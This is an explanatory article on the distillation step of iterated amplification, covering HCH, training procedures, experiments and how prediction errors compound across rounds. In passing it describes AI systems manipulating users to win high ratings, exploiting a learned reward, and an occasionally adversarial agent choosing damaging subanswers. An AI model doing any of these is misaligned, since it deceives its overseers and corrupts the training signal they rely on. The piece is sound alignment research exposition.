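# Predicting amplified judgments: the distillation step of iterated amplification

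## What is iterated amplification, and what does distillation do in it?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that are too large for a person to do or even judge. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed the idea in a series of essays. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned it into a training procedure and ran it on small algorithmic puzzles. A person works through a question slowly, with copies of an AI model answering parts of it. In the distillation step, a fast model learns to predict the resulting answers, and copies of the fast model then serve as assistants for harder questions. Many writers call the whole method iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. The name has since spread to industry. *Cogito v1 preview*, Deep Cogito's model card for a group of openly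 released language models, lists IDA as the training method and describes it as a form of iterative self-improvement.

Any machine-learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. A program can count the score in a game of Go, and people can label photographs. Neither approach works for setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Christiano and colleagues call such tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can't do them or take in enough to judge how well a machine did them. The usual fallback is a proxy, a simpler quantity that usually correlates with the real goal. For example, a system can be trained on reported user satisfaction, but if it is trained hard enough, it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

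Iterated amplification is an attempt to build the missing training signal from many small judgments that people can make. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language announcement of the work, explains that a person must be able to identify the smaller components of a piece of the task and to do very small instances directly, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

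### Two designs for a transit system

Christiano and colleagues use the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A model could learn to imitate people's judgments about the designs, but those judgments may be far from the best available. It could instead learn from how transit systems turn out in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to collect.

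Iterated amplification starts instead from an overseer, the person whose judgment the training should extend. In experiments, a program sometimes stands in for the person. Before choosing a design, the overseer asks copies of the current model a set of subquestions: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. The overseer then uses the answers to decide. This procedure is called amplification. The overseer and the model copies together form the amplified process, written Amplifyᴴ(X) in the 2018 paper, where H is the human and X is the model. The answer they reach is the amplified verdict.

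Each subquestion splits again. To compare usefulness, someone has to forecast how many people will ride, check capacity at the bottlenecks, and look for groups of riders whom one design serves badly. To compare cost, someone has to find similar projects and their construction costs, and decide how to weigh money spent now against money spent decades later. That weighting depends on interest rates and on how much the city simply prefers the near future to the distant one. Facts and values are mixed at every level, and the model has to learn both from how the overseer combines the answers.

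The next step is distillation, in which the model trains on pairs of questions and amplified verdicts until it can give the verdict directly, without subquestions. Copies of this distilled predictor become the assistants for the next amplification. A round consists of one amplification followed by one distillation.

At first the model answers at random, so the assistants are no help and the overseer can answer only questions simple enough to answer alone. The model learns those answers. The overseer can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, the model learns these answers too, and the range of questions keeps growing. In the transit case, the model would learn to estimate the average wait at a single stop before it could choose between two whole designs.

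Tasks do not have to be split cleverly. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, the model can still learn from their verdict. The copies can work one after another, and nobody has to manage their incentives or internal politics. Christiano and colleagues use these points, and the fact that human organisations often outperform individuals, to argue that realistic tasks will split well enough. Their experiments could not test this because a hand-written algorithm split the tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists as open questions which tasks split usefully and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when they do.

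*Capability amplification* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) gives a small example that takes twenty seconds. It imagines a model that can't answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The model can answer how solubility is measured and how much of each dissolves in a litre of water, which is 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person asking combines these answers and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. After distillation, the model should give that conclusion at once. In the full-size problem, the amplified process may take a day, and the distilled model has to predict its answer in one second.

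*Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from the research non-profit Ought, illustrates the gap between people's fast and slow judgments with a claim by the American politician Mitt Romney. He said in 2012 that as governor of Massachusetts he had cut the state's government, not just slowed its growth. A fast judgment is a guess, made within seconds, about whether that is true. A slow judgment comes after research and thought, and can take five hours. Ought treats predicting slow judgments as close to what distillation involves in the early rounds, when amplification still adds little.

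Fidelity is how closely a distilled predictor matches the verdicts of the process that trained it, including on unusual questions. These questions matter because a transit model could agree with the amplified process about nearly every ordinary pair of designs and still misjudge the one design with a tunnel under a flood plain.

### HCH, the ideal behind the rounds

Distillation would be unnecessary if the overseer could consult people instead of a model, and those people could consult others in turn. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, a recursive abbreviation for "humans consulting HCH". In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered this as the most precise definition he had of what a person would conclude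 with unlimited help, but granted that it had plenty of problems.

Chi Nguyen's explainer *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, which includes Christiano's comments, describes the same process with a woman called Rosa. Her problem is too big for her working memory and her lifespan. She hands pieces of it to copies of herself, and they hand smaller pieces to further copies. Each copy combines the answers it gets and passes the result upward. The process ends when Rosa has her solution, or when more copies would no longer change the answer.

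We can connect HCH to the rounds by substitution. Let ∅ stand for a model that does nothing, H for what the human does with their other tools, and a plus sign for amplification. ∅⁺ is a computation that uses only H, and ∅⁺⁺ uses H and ∅⁺. Since ∅⁺ consists of calls to H, ∅⁺⁺ also reduces to calls to H, but more of them. The same step works for ∅⁺⁺⁺ and onward. *Capability amplification* argues that under some simple technical assumptions the sequence converges to a fixed point very similar to HCH, which has a short definition even though nobody could compute it.

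That derivation leaves out distillation. With distillation, the model learns to predict what the overseer says after consulting the previous model, even when the previous model makes mistakes. This differs from predicting HCH itself and will generally give worse predictions, but people can collect training data for it, whereas nobody can obtain even one true HCH answer.

HCH may also have limits that perfect distillation would not remove. The essay's test case is writing a very good textbook on general relativity using copies of a person who has never encountered calculus, each working for one day. A day may be too short for any copy to understand the theory. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, which would still have to write correct sentences about the theory together. Christiano thought this sounded hard.

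### What the tree costs without distillation

Suppose every question splits into k subquestions, the splitting goes n levels deep, and a person works at every point of the tree. The number of human steps is

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ = (kⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (k − 1).

The bottom level makes up most of the sum, so the total is roughly kⁿ steps. If k = 10 and n = 6, for example, one comparison of two transit designs takes 1,111,111 human steps. At ten minutes a step, this is about 185,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 93 people.

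With distillation, a question in any round takes one human step and about k model calls, because the assistants answer their subquestions directly without splitting them. The tree needs seven rounds: one for the questions at the bottom, which the overseer answers alone, and one for each of the six levels above. Training takes many examples. If each round uses 10,000 questions, the total is 70,000 human steps and 600,000 model calls. Getting 10,000 top-level verdicts from the full tree would take people about 11 billion steps.

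With N questions per round, distillation reduces human work from about N × kⁿ steps to N × (n + 1). Each extra level of depth adds one round instead of multiplying the work by k. After training, judging a new pair of designs takes a single model call.

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, make the same point with arithmetic. The product 384 × 19 splits into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19. Then 300 × 19 splits into 300 × 10 and 300 × 9, 84 × 19 splits into 80 × 19 and 4 × 19, and so on until the products are simple enough to memorize. Splitting every problem all the way down can require exponentially many model calls as problems get larger. A model that has already learned the intermediate products doesn't need to split them further. But Evans and colleagues warn that one cannot in general compress an exponential tree of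 calls into one call, and they consider perfect distillation unlikely.

Distillation's saving therefore comes with some loss of ability. In Nguyen's simple account, a system starts at ability X, amplification raises it to X + a, and distillation lowers it to X + a − d. A round is worth running only if a is larger than d. This account simplifies ability to a single number, so it misses cases where, for example, a transit model keeps all of the amplified process's knowledge about costs but loses most of its knowledge about risks.

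### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in much this way. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it began with random moves. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move in training, a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. The search usually picks much stronger moves than the network would alone. The network then trains to match the search's move probabilities, and the cycle repeats with the improved network. The search corresponds to amplification, and the network's training corresponds to distillation.

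Silver and colleagues also measured how much weaker the fast network is than the slow search. A larger version, trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Its network alone, always playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four, so a gap of 2,130 points is enormous. Still, the network had learned a great deal from search. Its rating without search was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, and that version did search ahead.

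The rules of Go determine who wins a game, and AlphaGo Zero's network trains on that result as well as on the search. If the network and the search misjudge a position in the same way, the actual winner is evidence of the error. Iterated amplification has no outside score. In the transit example, the standard for a good design is implicit in how the overseer combines the answers about usefulness, cost and risk. OpenAI says that AlphaGo Zero reinforces an existing training signal, whereas iterated amplification builds one from scratch. If a distilled predictor learns to underweight disruption from construction, the overseer in the next round gets answers with that bias and may not notice it.

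### What has to survive each round

Christiano hoped that each round would add ability while preserving the overseer's intent. The reasoning is by induction, starting with a model trained to try to do what the overseer wants. Amplification preserves the intent if the overseer, working with such models as assistants, still reaches judgments in line with what they want. Distillation preserves it if a model that learns to predict those judgments picks up no aims of its own and loses nothing the overseer cares about. If both hold, the next round can start with assistants that are more capable and still try to do what the overseer wants.

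An AI can have the right intent and still fail. In Nguyen's example, an AI tries to paint a wall the colour its user wants but may misjudge which colour that is. Christiano commented on the explainer that the method aims to prevent intentional catastrophic actions but does not promise to prevent catastrophic mistakes. A distilled predictor could therefore fail the transit planners by forecasting poorly or by pursuing something other than a good transit system. Only the second failure would break the induction as Christiano framed it.

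Distillation in iterated amplification may be safer than ordinary training on a hard task, because the model always learns from a more capable system that can supervise it as well as supply answers. But that system is a team of weaker models with a person in charge, so the argument holds only if the team can oversee a new model that is stronger than any of its members.

Christiano expected one of the two steps, amplification or distillation, to contain almost all of the difficulty. His agenda concentrated on amplification, partly because distillation is closer to what mainstream machine learning already studies. But people would use the distilled predictor, and every later overseer depends on its answers. The scheme's success therefore depends on what a fast model loses when it learns to predict a slow process, and on whether that loss stays small from one round to the next.

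## How is a fast model trained to predict the amplified verdict?

Christiano and colleagues treat distillation as ordinary supervised learning on amplified verdicts. The hard part is collecting enough verdicts, because training the model X takes millions of them and no person can help produce that many. Their 2018 algorithm therefore trains a second model, H′, to imitate the overseer and produce verdicts without a person.

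### The four processes

In the actual program, amplification and distillation do not take turns. Four processes run side by side:

1. The program draws a question Q at random. The overseer H asks a subquestion, X answers it, and they repeat this a fixed number of times before H gives a final answer A. The program stores the whole transcript: Q, every subquestion and subanswer, and A.
2. H′ trains on these transcripts. It learns to predict which subquestion H asks next and which final answer H gives.
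3. The program draws more questions and answers them with H′ in the overseer's place. From these runs it records the pairs (Q, A).
4. X trains on the pairs.

Permutation powering, one of the paper's five test tasks, makes a good worked example. A permutation σ is a rule that rearranges a set of elements. Suppose there are eight elements, and σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 5 and 5 back to 1, while the other three move among themselves. A question asks where an element x ends up after σ acts on it k times, written σᵏ(x). The overseer can look up a single application of σ and splits everything else by halving the power:

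σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find σ¹³(1), the overseer asks X for σ⁶(1), and a well-trained X answers 4. The overseer then asks for σ⁶(4), gets 7, looks up σ(7) and reports 2. Once H′ has learned the halving rule, it follows the same steps and gives X the question "σ¹³(1)" with the answer "2". X's training pair does not include the intermediate answers, 4 and 7.

X learns squares and cubes first, because they need only lookups. It then learns powers 4 to 7, which split into squares and cubes, followed by powers 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63. Computing σ⁶³(x) by lookups alone takes 63 lookups, while an overseer with a trained X needs two subanswers and one lookup.

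For this to work, X must be trained on enough easy questions. If the program drew k uniformly from 2 to 63, more than half the questions would have an exponent of 32 or above, and only 3% would involve squares or cubes. Christiano and colleagues instead drew the number of binary digits in k first, from two to six, so each length accounts for about a fifth of the questions.

H′ has less to learn than X. It learns how to split questions and combine answers, and it never receives the full table that defines σ. But it has to keep training throughout, because the overseer's decisions depend on X's subanswers, which change as X improves. Any mistake H′ makes in imitating the overseer also ends up in X's training pairs.

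The copy of X that supplies subanswers is a running average of X's recent versions, taken over about 1,000 batches of training, rather than the newest version. Without the average, every update to X would immediately change the verdicts that X is trained to predict. In early experiments, averaging seemed to make training more stable without slowing learning much.

When subanswers contradict each other, the overseer can return a question mark instead of an answer. The program starts with puzzles of size 8 and makes them larger, up to size 64, whenever X correctly predicts at least 85% of the verdicts in its data, not counting question marks. This rule compares X with the amplified verdicts, so it would still work on tasks where nobody knows the true answers.

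### Results on five puzzles

A hand-written program played the overseer in all five tasks. The last column gives the number of times the training called on it.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications of σ? | Halve the power | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable in a list of definitions? | Look up its definition and evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
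| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from s to t in a network? | Find the first stop, ask for the distance from there and add one | 24,000 |

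For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model on true answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification reached similar accuracy with modestly more training steps, although X was always slightly less accurate than the amplified process it imitated. Iterated amplification also needed about twice the computation per question, because producing one verdict took between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′. The program used each verdict about ten times, which kept the computation from rising further.

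In 2018, a model learned these tasks from instructions for splitting them, without true answers to the full questions. The small number of calls is weaker evidence about how many would be needed with people, because H′ only had to learn a short program that always behaves the same way. A person's way of splitting a transit question is much harder to imitate, and Christiano and colleagues expected that H′ might have to be a high-quality language model.

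The researchers listed other simplifications. The puzzles have computable answers, which made progress easy to measure, but the method is meant for tasks without them. X learned by supervised prediction, though the researchers suspected that many important uses would need a learned reward. The starting set of questions already covered every subquestion that would come up, but in a realistic setting the designer would have to build such a set. OpenAI added that using a real person would bring complications, and put that off.

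### Verdicts, steps or a reward

X can learn from the amplified process in at least three ways, and each one copies something different.

If X predicts the final verdict, it outputs the conclusion without the reasoning. Training raises the probability that X gives to the recorded answer. If the amplified process picks the first of two transit designs in seven runs out of ten, the best possible predictor gives that design a probability of 70%. It also reproduces the mistakes in the verdicts, since the training data doesn't mark them as mistakes. X doesn't have to work the way the overseer did. In the puzzles, the trained model could learn a shortcut that treats the whole question at once.

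X can also imitate the steps by writing out the subquestions, the subanswers and how they combine. H′ already does part of this. A transit planner could then check where a cost estimate came from, and X could use its own intermediate results. But X would be slower, since it has to produce all that text. It may also learn the form of the steps without their quality. *On-Policy Distillation*, an explanation of a newer training method by the AI company Thinking Machines, warns that a student model can learn its teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its factual accuracy.

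The remaining option is to learn a reward. The overseer, with help from the assistants, compares pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict which one the overseer prefers. X then trains by reinforcement learning to produce outputs that score highly. This copies the overseer's standard instead of the overseer's answers, so X could design a better transit system than the overseer would have. But the reward model gives X no worked answer to stay close to, and X may find designs that the reward model scores too highly.

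### Summarising books with human judges

An OpenAI team that included Christiano later used a similar scheme with real people in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The team trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, most of them novels of over 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book.

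People supplied the training signal at every level. They wrote summaries for the model to imitate, or chose the better of two that the model had written. At the higher levels they read the model's summaries of the parts instead of the book, so the model assisted them. Reading and summarising a whole book took a person over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. One model summary of Barack Obama's memoir left out his presidency.

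The project also compared imitation with reward learning using equal numbers of human examples, on the lowest-level summaries and with a smaller model. Training on 5,000 written summaries plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 written summaries. Training on 10,000 of each worked clearly better than training on 20,000 written summaries. A comparison also took about a third as long to collect as a written summary. Once a model writes passable summaries, an hour of human work seems to improve it more when spent on comparisons to train a reward than on writing more summaries.

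Training worked less well at the higher levels. There, the model had to work from its own summaries, which differed from those it had trained on. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. They did not measure it systematically, but more training on the lowest level usually improved ratings one level up. Training on only the first part of each book's tree worked about as well as training on all of it. Their last large model, trained on full trees, was noticeably worse than the one before, and they could not rule out a bug.

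The judges also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. They judged each summary only against the text one level below it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for someone's hand for a dance, which the model summarized as a marriage proposal. A judge one level up would see only the proposal and have no reason to mark it down.

The project trained a model to do each step quickly, but left out the part of distillation in which a single model learns to turn a book directly into its summary. The whole tree therefore still had to run for every new book. The project's GPT-3 models could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, far less than a novel.

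### Correcting the student on its own text

A similar mismatch arises within a single long answer. A student model trained only on its teacher's text is never trained to continue after its own mistakes, so one mistake makes further mistakes more likely. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades every token of it. The penalty for a token is

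log (student's probability) − log (teacher's probability).

If both models give a token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is zero. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher 0.01, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9. The average of this penalty over the student's text is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student is from the teacher. The forward version averages over the teacher's text instead.

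In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher penalized the phrases where the reasoning went wrong, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the text before it. The method therefore corrects a written argument where it first goes wrong and does not check the conclusion separately.

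On-policy distillation also takes relatively little compute. Thinking Machines cites results from the developers of the Qwen3 models on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Their student model scored 55.0% after training on teacher text. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In its own test, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise a model's score from 60% to 70%, and estimated that further training on teacher text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute.

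It is less clear how much of this comes from using the student's own text. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the source of the text separately from the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL worked well with either model's text, while reverse KL worked better with the student's own. Training on student text helped models generalise to harder arithmetic puzzles, but that advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning.

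Distillation may also teach skills better than it teaches facts. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), students went from almost no correct answers to more than 95% when the teacher had a new skill, but never got above about 30% when the teacher knew facts they lacked. A transit model might therefore learn how the overseer weighs cost against usefulness, but not what comparable projects cost.

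A student may score higher without having learned the teacher's answers, so a test of fidelity has to compare the two models' answers directly. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared a teacher that had gone through extra reinforcement learning with a larger one trained by the same recipe as the student. The teacher with extra reinforcement learning improved the student even on problems that this teacher always got wrong, while the larger teacher did not help even on problems that it always got right. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* similarly concludes that a teacher needs abilities that are new to the student, as well as a compatible way of thinking.

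### When the teacher's guidance fades

The teacher also becomes less useful as the student's text gets longer. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a small model start solving competition problems and a much larger one take over. The more the small model had written, the less often the large model reached the right answer. The large model's next-token predictions were also less confident than when it continued its own text.

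An unsure teacher gives little guidance. If it considers a hundred possible next tokens equally likely, its part of the penalty is the same for all of them, so the student learns nothing about which one is right. Liu and colleagues argue that the rest of the signal reinforces the student's existing tendencies. Their formula suggests that a completely undecided teacher instead pushes the student to spread its choices, because the penalty is then largest on the tokens the student rates most likely.

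The effect on final scores was smaller than the effect on the teacher. When Liu and colleagues raised the length limit in training from about 9,000 tokens to 39,000, the student's score on the 2024 competition fell from 45.8% to 43.3%. The student attempted each of the 30 problems eight times, so it gave six fewer correct answers out of 240.

Their remedy is to look one token ahead and reward the student for choices that leave the teacher more confident. This raised a larger student's average score on six tests by 2.57 points. When they gave the reward ten times its usual weight, the student wrote repetitive text that made the teacher confident but didn't solve the problems. A predictor that gives its verdict in a few words would largely avoid the problem of length, but one that imitates the overseer's steps could still have it.

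### Teachers with extra information

On-policy distillation needs a probability for every token, which a human overseer can't supply. One solution is to use a copy of the student, given extra information, as the teacher. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model criticise a strong model's answer. A copy of the strong model that could see the criticism then gave a probability for each token of the answer, and the strong model learned to match those probabilities without seeing the criticism. This could work in iterated amplification if the teacher saw the assistants' subanswers and the student saw only the question.

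Jin and colleagues measured both halves of this process on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The strong model scored 61.6% alone and 72.1% when it could revise its answer after reading the criticism. After distillation, it scored up to 68.7% without criticism. Training kept about two-thirds of the gain, although the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different settings and versions of the critic. On difficult science questions, the average score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

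The method also depends on knowing the right answers, because it keeps a criticism only if the revised answer is correct and the criticism is relevant and useful. Without this filter, the training data would include misleading criticisms, which in earlier tests could make the strong model worse. Tasks beyond human scale have no known correct answers, so the amplified process would have to filter the criticisms itself.

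### Language models in the full loop

Some language-model developers now alternate between a slow improvement step and distillation, but without an overseer who splits questions. The *GLM-4.5* technical report (2025) describes training an agent by reinforcement learning until progress slows. The developers then train a better starting model on the agent's responses and resume reinforcement learning from that model on harder tasks.

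Deep Cogito amplifies a model with techniques such as reasoning before answering, checking answers and sampling several responses. The company says it is an advantage that the model isn't bound by an overseer's limits, whereas Christiano's scheme relies on the overseer to keep the model's aims right. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) covers four models of up to 671 billion parameters. Three learned mainly to give the results of reasoning directly. The largest was also trained on the reasoning itself, and its reasoning was 60% shorter than that of DeepSeek R1, a comparable model. These results measure ability and reasoning length, not how often a direct answer matches the reasoned one.

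*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest match to the 2018 algorithm. The researchers gave a model problems that were already split into parts. With no human overseer, the model answered the parts, a rule combined the answers, and the model trained on the results before moving to larger problems. In one task, it planned routes through connected rooms, starting with single rooms and adding one room per round for 12 rounds. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on one room averaged 80.9% on layouts of 2 to 13 rooms. The same loop also improved language models that wrote short command-line programs and answered questions in several steps.

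Shin and colleagues also tested a task in which the rule for combining answers sometimes fails. The rule added long numbers in blocks and placed the results side by side, which gives the wrong answer when a digit carries from one block to the next. A filter removed sums with such carries from the training data, but the model still learned to solve them, perhaps because it had practised carrying within blocks.

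In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The rule took the longer of the runs found in the string's two halves, so it missed any run that crossed the middle. A filter again removed the wrong answers, but the model did not learn to handle the cases the rule missed. Its accuracy fell almost to zero when a run across the middle was three symbols longer than the longest run in either half. Every answer left in the training data was correct, but none of the examples contained such a run.

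## How do small prediction errors grow from round to round?

A distilled predictor can give a wrong answer because the model is too small to represent the amplified process, because it trained on too few verdicts, because the question is unlike its training questions, or because it correctly learned a verdict that was already wrong. The last kind of error is inherited from the verdict, while the first three arise in the current round and make up the distillation error δ, the chance that the predictor's answer differs from the amplified verdict.

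### Errors that arise within a round

More verdicts help most when the model can represent the amplified process. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study models that learn to write a sequence by predicting one token at a time. If some setting of the model's parameters matches the target exactly, the bound on lost quality does not depend on the sequence's length and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it.

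If no setting of the model's parameters matches the target, as can happen when a developer distills a powerful teacher into a weaker student, some error remains no matter how many examples there are. Ordinary training may also produce a model whose squared distance from the target grows in proportion to the number of tokens, even though another setting would come much closer. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid this in general. This is another reason to train a small model to give its verdict in a few words.

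In iterated amplification, one model also has to answer both the easy subquestions and the hard questions built from them. Christiano and colleagues note that the mix of training questions determines how the model divides its capacity between the two kinds.

A change in the mix of questions can also make the average error rate misleading. Suppose a predictor is wrong on 0.1% of its training questions, and all its errors concern tunnels, which make up 1% of the questions. It is wrong about tunnels 10% of the time. If the next overseer compares two underground designs and half the subquestions concern tunnels, 5% of the subanswers will be wrong. The designer can't fully test for this in advance, because the subquestions depend on what overseers will ask once their assistants are more capable.

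### The basic recursion

Let eₙ be the accumulated error, the chance that the predictor of round n departs from what an error-free process would have said. In round 1 the overseer answers alone, so there is nothing to inherit and e₁ = δ. In every later round the overseer asks k subquestions, and each subanswer is wrong with probability eₙ₋₁. Assume that one wrong subanswer is enough to spoil the verdict. The chance that at least one of the k subanswers is wrong is at most k·eₙ₋₁, and distillation adds at most δ:

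eₙ ≤ δ + k·eₙ₋₁

Substituting the same formula for eₙ₋₁, then for eₙ₋₂, and so on down to e₁ gives

eₙ ≤ δ(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹) = δ(kⁿ − 1) / (k − 1).

With δ = 0.001 and k = 3, the bound is 0.1% in round 1, then 0.4%, 1.3%, 4.0%, 12.1% and 36.4%. In round 7 it passes 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The sum in brackets is the number of points in the full tree of questions. For the transit tree, which has 1,111,111 points, the bound guarantees an error of at most 1% at the top only if δ is below about nine in a billion. No practical test could confirm that δ is that small. For example, a predictor that made no mistakes on 10,000 fresh questions could still have an error rate of 0.03%.

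The bound holds even if the errors are not independent, because the chance that at least one error occurs is never more than the sum of their individual chances. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a similar bound for step-by-step reasoning, where the error rate at each step may depend in any way on the earlier steps. When an overseer chooses each subquestion after reading the earlier subanswers, the error rate for each subanswer may also depend on the earlier ones.

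Dependence between errors affects how close the true error comes to the bound. If all errors are independent, the predictor in the example is wrong 31% of the time after six rounds, 66% after seven and 96% after eight. If the assistants always fail on the same occasions, the chance that at least one of three subanswers is wrong equals the chance that a single one is wrong, so each round adds only δ and the error after six rounds is 0.6%. Copies of one model probably share many weaknesses, so the true error may lie between these figures.

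In 2016, Christiano gave an example of how errors can grow, which the textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* works through. Each decision goes wrong 1% of the time, a process combines ten of them, and any single failure spoils the result. The combination then fails 9.6% of the time, which Christiano rounded to 10%. Repeating this step raises the failure rate to 63%, and a third round raises it to over 99.99%. Christiano warned that after several amplifications the failure probability could quickly approach 1, even if it started out exponentially small. A failure rate of one in a billion, for example, reaches about 10% after eight amplifications.

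Christiano had in mind an agent that usually follows the overseer's wishes but occasionally works against them. Such an agent might pick the subanswer that does the most damage, so it is reasonable to assume that one failure ruins the whole answer. An honest mistake about construction costs is less likely to ruin it.

### When errors level off

An overseer with a slightly wrong cost estimate may still choose the right transit design. Let s be the probability that a wrong subanswer spoils the verdict. If we ignore errors that do harm only in combination, the recursion becomes

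eₙ ≤ δ + k·s·eₙ₋₁.

If k·s is below 1, only part of the error from each round carries over to the next, and the total never exceeds δ / (1 − k·s). With three subquestions and s = 1/6, k·s is 0.5. Starting from δ = 0.001, the bound goes from 0.1% to 0.15% to 0.175% and levels off at 0.2%. The table gives the bound for other values of k·s, with the same δ.

| k·s | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Long run |
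|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.41% | 0.65% | 0.88% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | keeps growing |
| 1.2 | 0.74% | 2.6% | 18.7% | keeps growing |
| 3 | 12.1% | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Values of 0.9 and 1.2 are hard to tell apart over five rounds but give very different results after twenty. A short experiment may therefore miss a problem that would ruin a longer one.

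With ten subquestions, a wrong subanswer must be harmless more than 90% of the time for errors to level off. Whether that is realistic depends on how the overseer combines the answers. Suppose a transit budget has ten equal items and each estimate is off by 5%. If the errors go in random directions, the total is typically off by about 1.6%, which will rarely change the choice of design. If every estimate is 5% too low, the total is also 5% too low. Shared bias is the more worrying case because the estimates come from copies of one model. It also limits how much the overseer can gain by taking a vote among several copies.

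The overseer can also check subanswers. In Christiano and colleagues' shortest-path puzzle, the hand-written overseer finds the first stop on a route by comparing the model's suggestion with a second candidate, which is sometimes a random neighbour of the starting point. It checks that each candidate is one step away. If only one passes, it returns that one. If both pass, it asks the model for their distances to the destination and returns the closer one. A nonsensical suggestion therefore does little harm. But when the overseer asks how far the first stop is from the destination, it adds one to the model's answer, so an error in that distance carries over into the overseer's own answer.

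Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, derive the same kind of limit for a model that repeatedly revises its own answers. Each revision corrects a wrong answer with probability f and breaks a right one with probability b, so the error rate e becomes

b + (1 − b − f)·e.

This is the levelling-off recursion with b in place of δ and 1 − b − f in place of k·s. Accuracy approaches f / (f + b). If f is 0.3 and b is 0.1, accuracy approaches 75%, so a model that starts at 60% improves. One that starts at 90% gets worse, because it has more right answers that can become wrong.

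Wu, Wang and colleagues also trained three language models on their own revisions, using competition mathematics problems without the answers. The models' average accuracy was 50.2% on a first attempt and 56.8% after revisions. After training, first attempts reached 56.0%, so distillation kept most of the gain. The researchers tested the models on the same problems they had trained them on, so the result doesn't measure how well the gain carries over to new problems. A theorem in the paper shows that repeated training moves the first attempt closer and closer to the result of endless revision, but it assumes exact distillation, which amounts to setting δ to zero.

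### Accuracy by depth in the 2018 puzzles

Permutation powering, the task of finding where an element ends up after a rule has moved it many times, is a hard case for the recursion. Because the rule never sends two elements to the same place, a wrong halfway point makes the final answer wrong too, unless another error happens to undo the first. So s is almost 1, and with two subquestions k·s is about 2. The puzzle has five depths, so the bound at the deepest is 31δ.

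Christiano and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the model and the amplified process separately at each depth during training. At each depth, the amplified process was slightly less accurate than the model was one depth below, because it inherited errors from the model's subanswers and needed several to be right at once. Distillation added further error, so the model was less accurate than the amplified process it was imitating.

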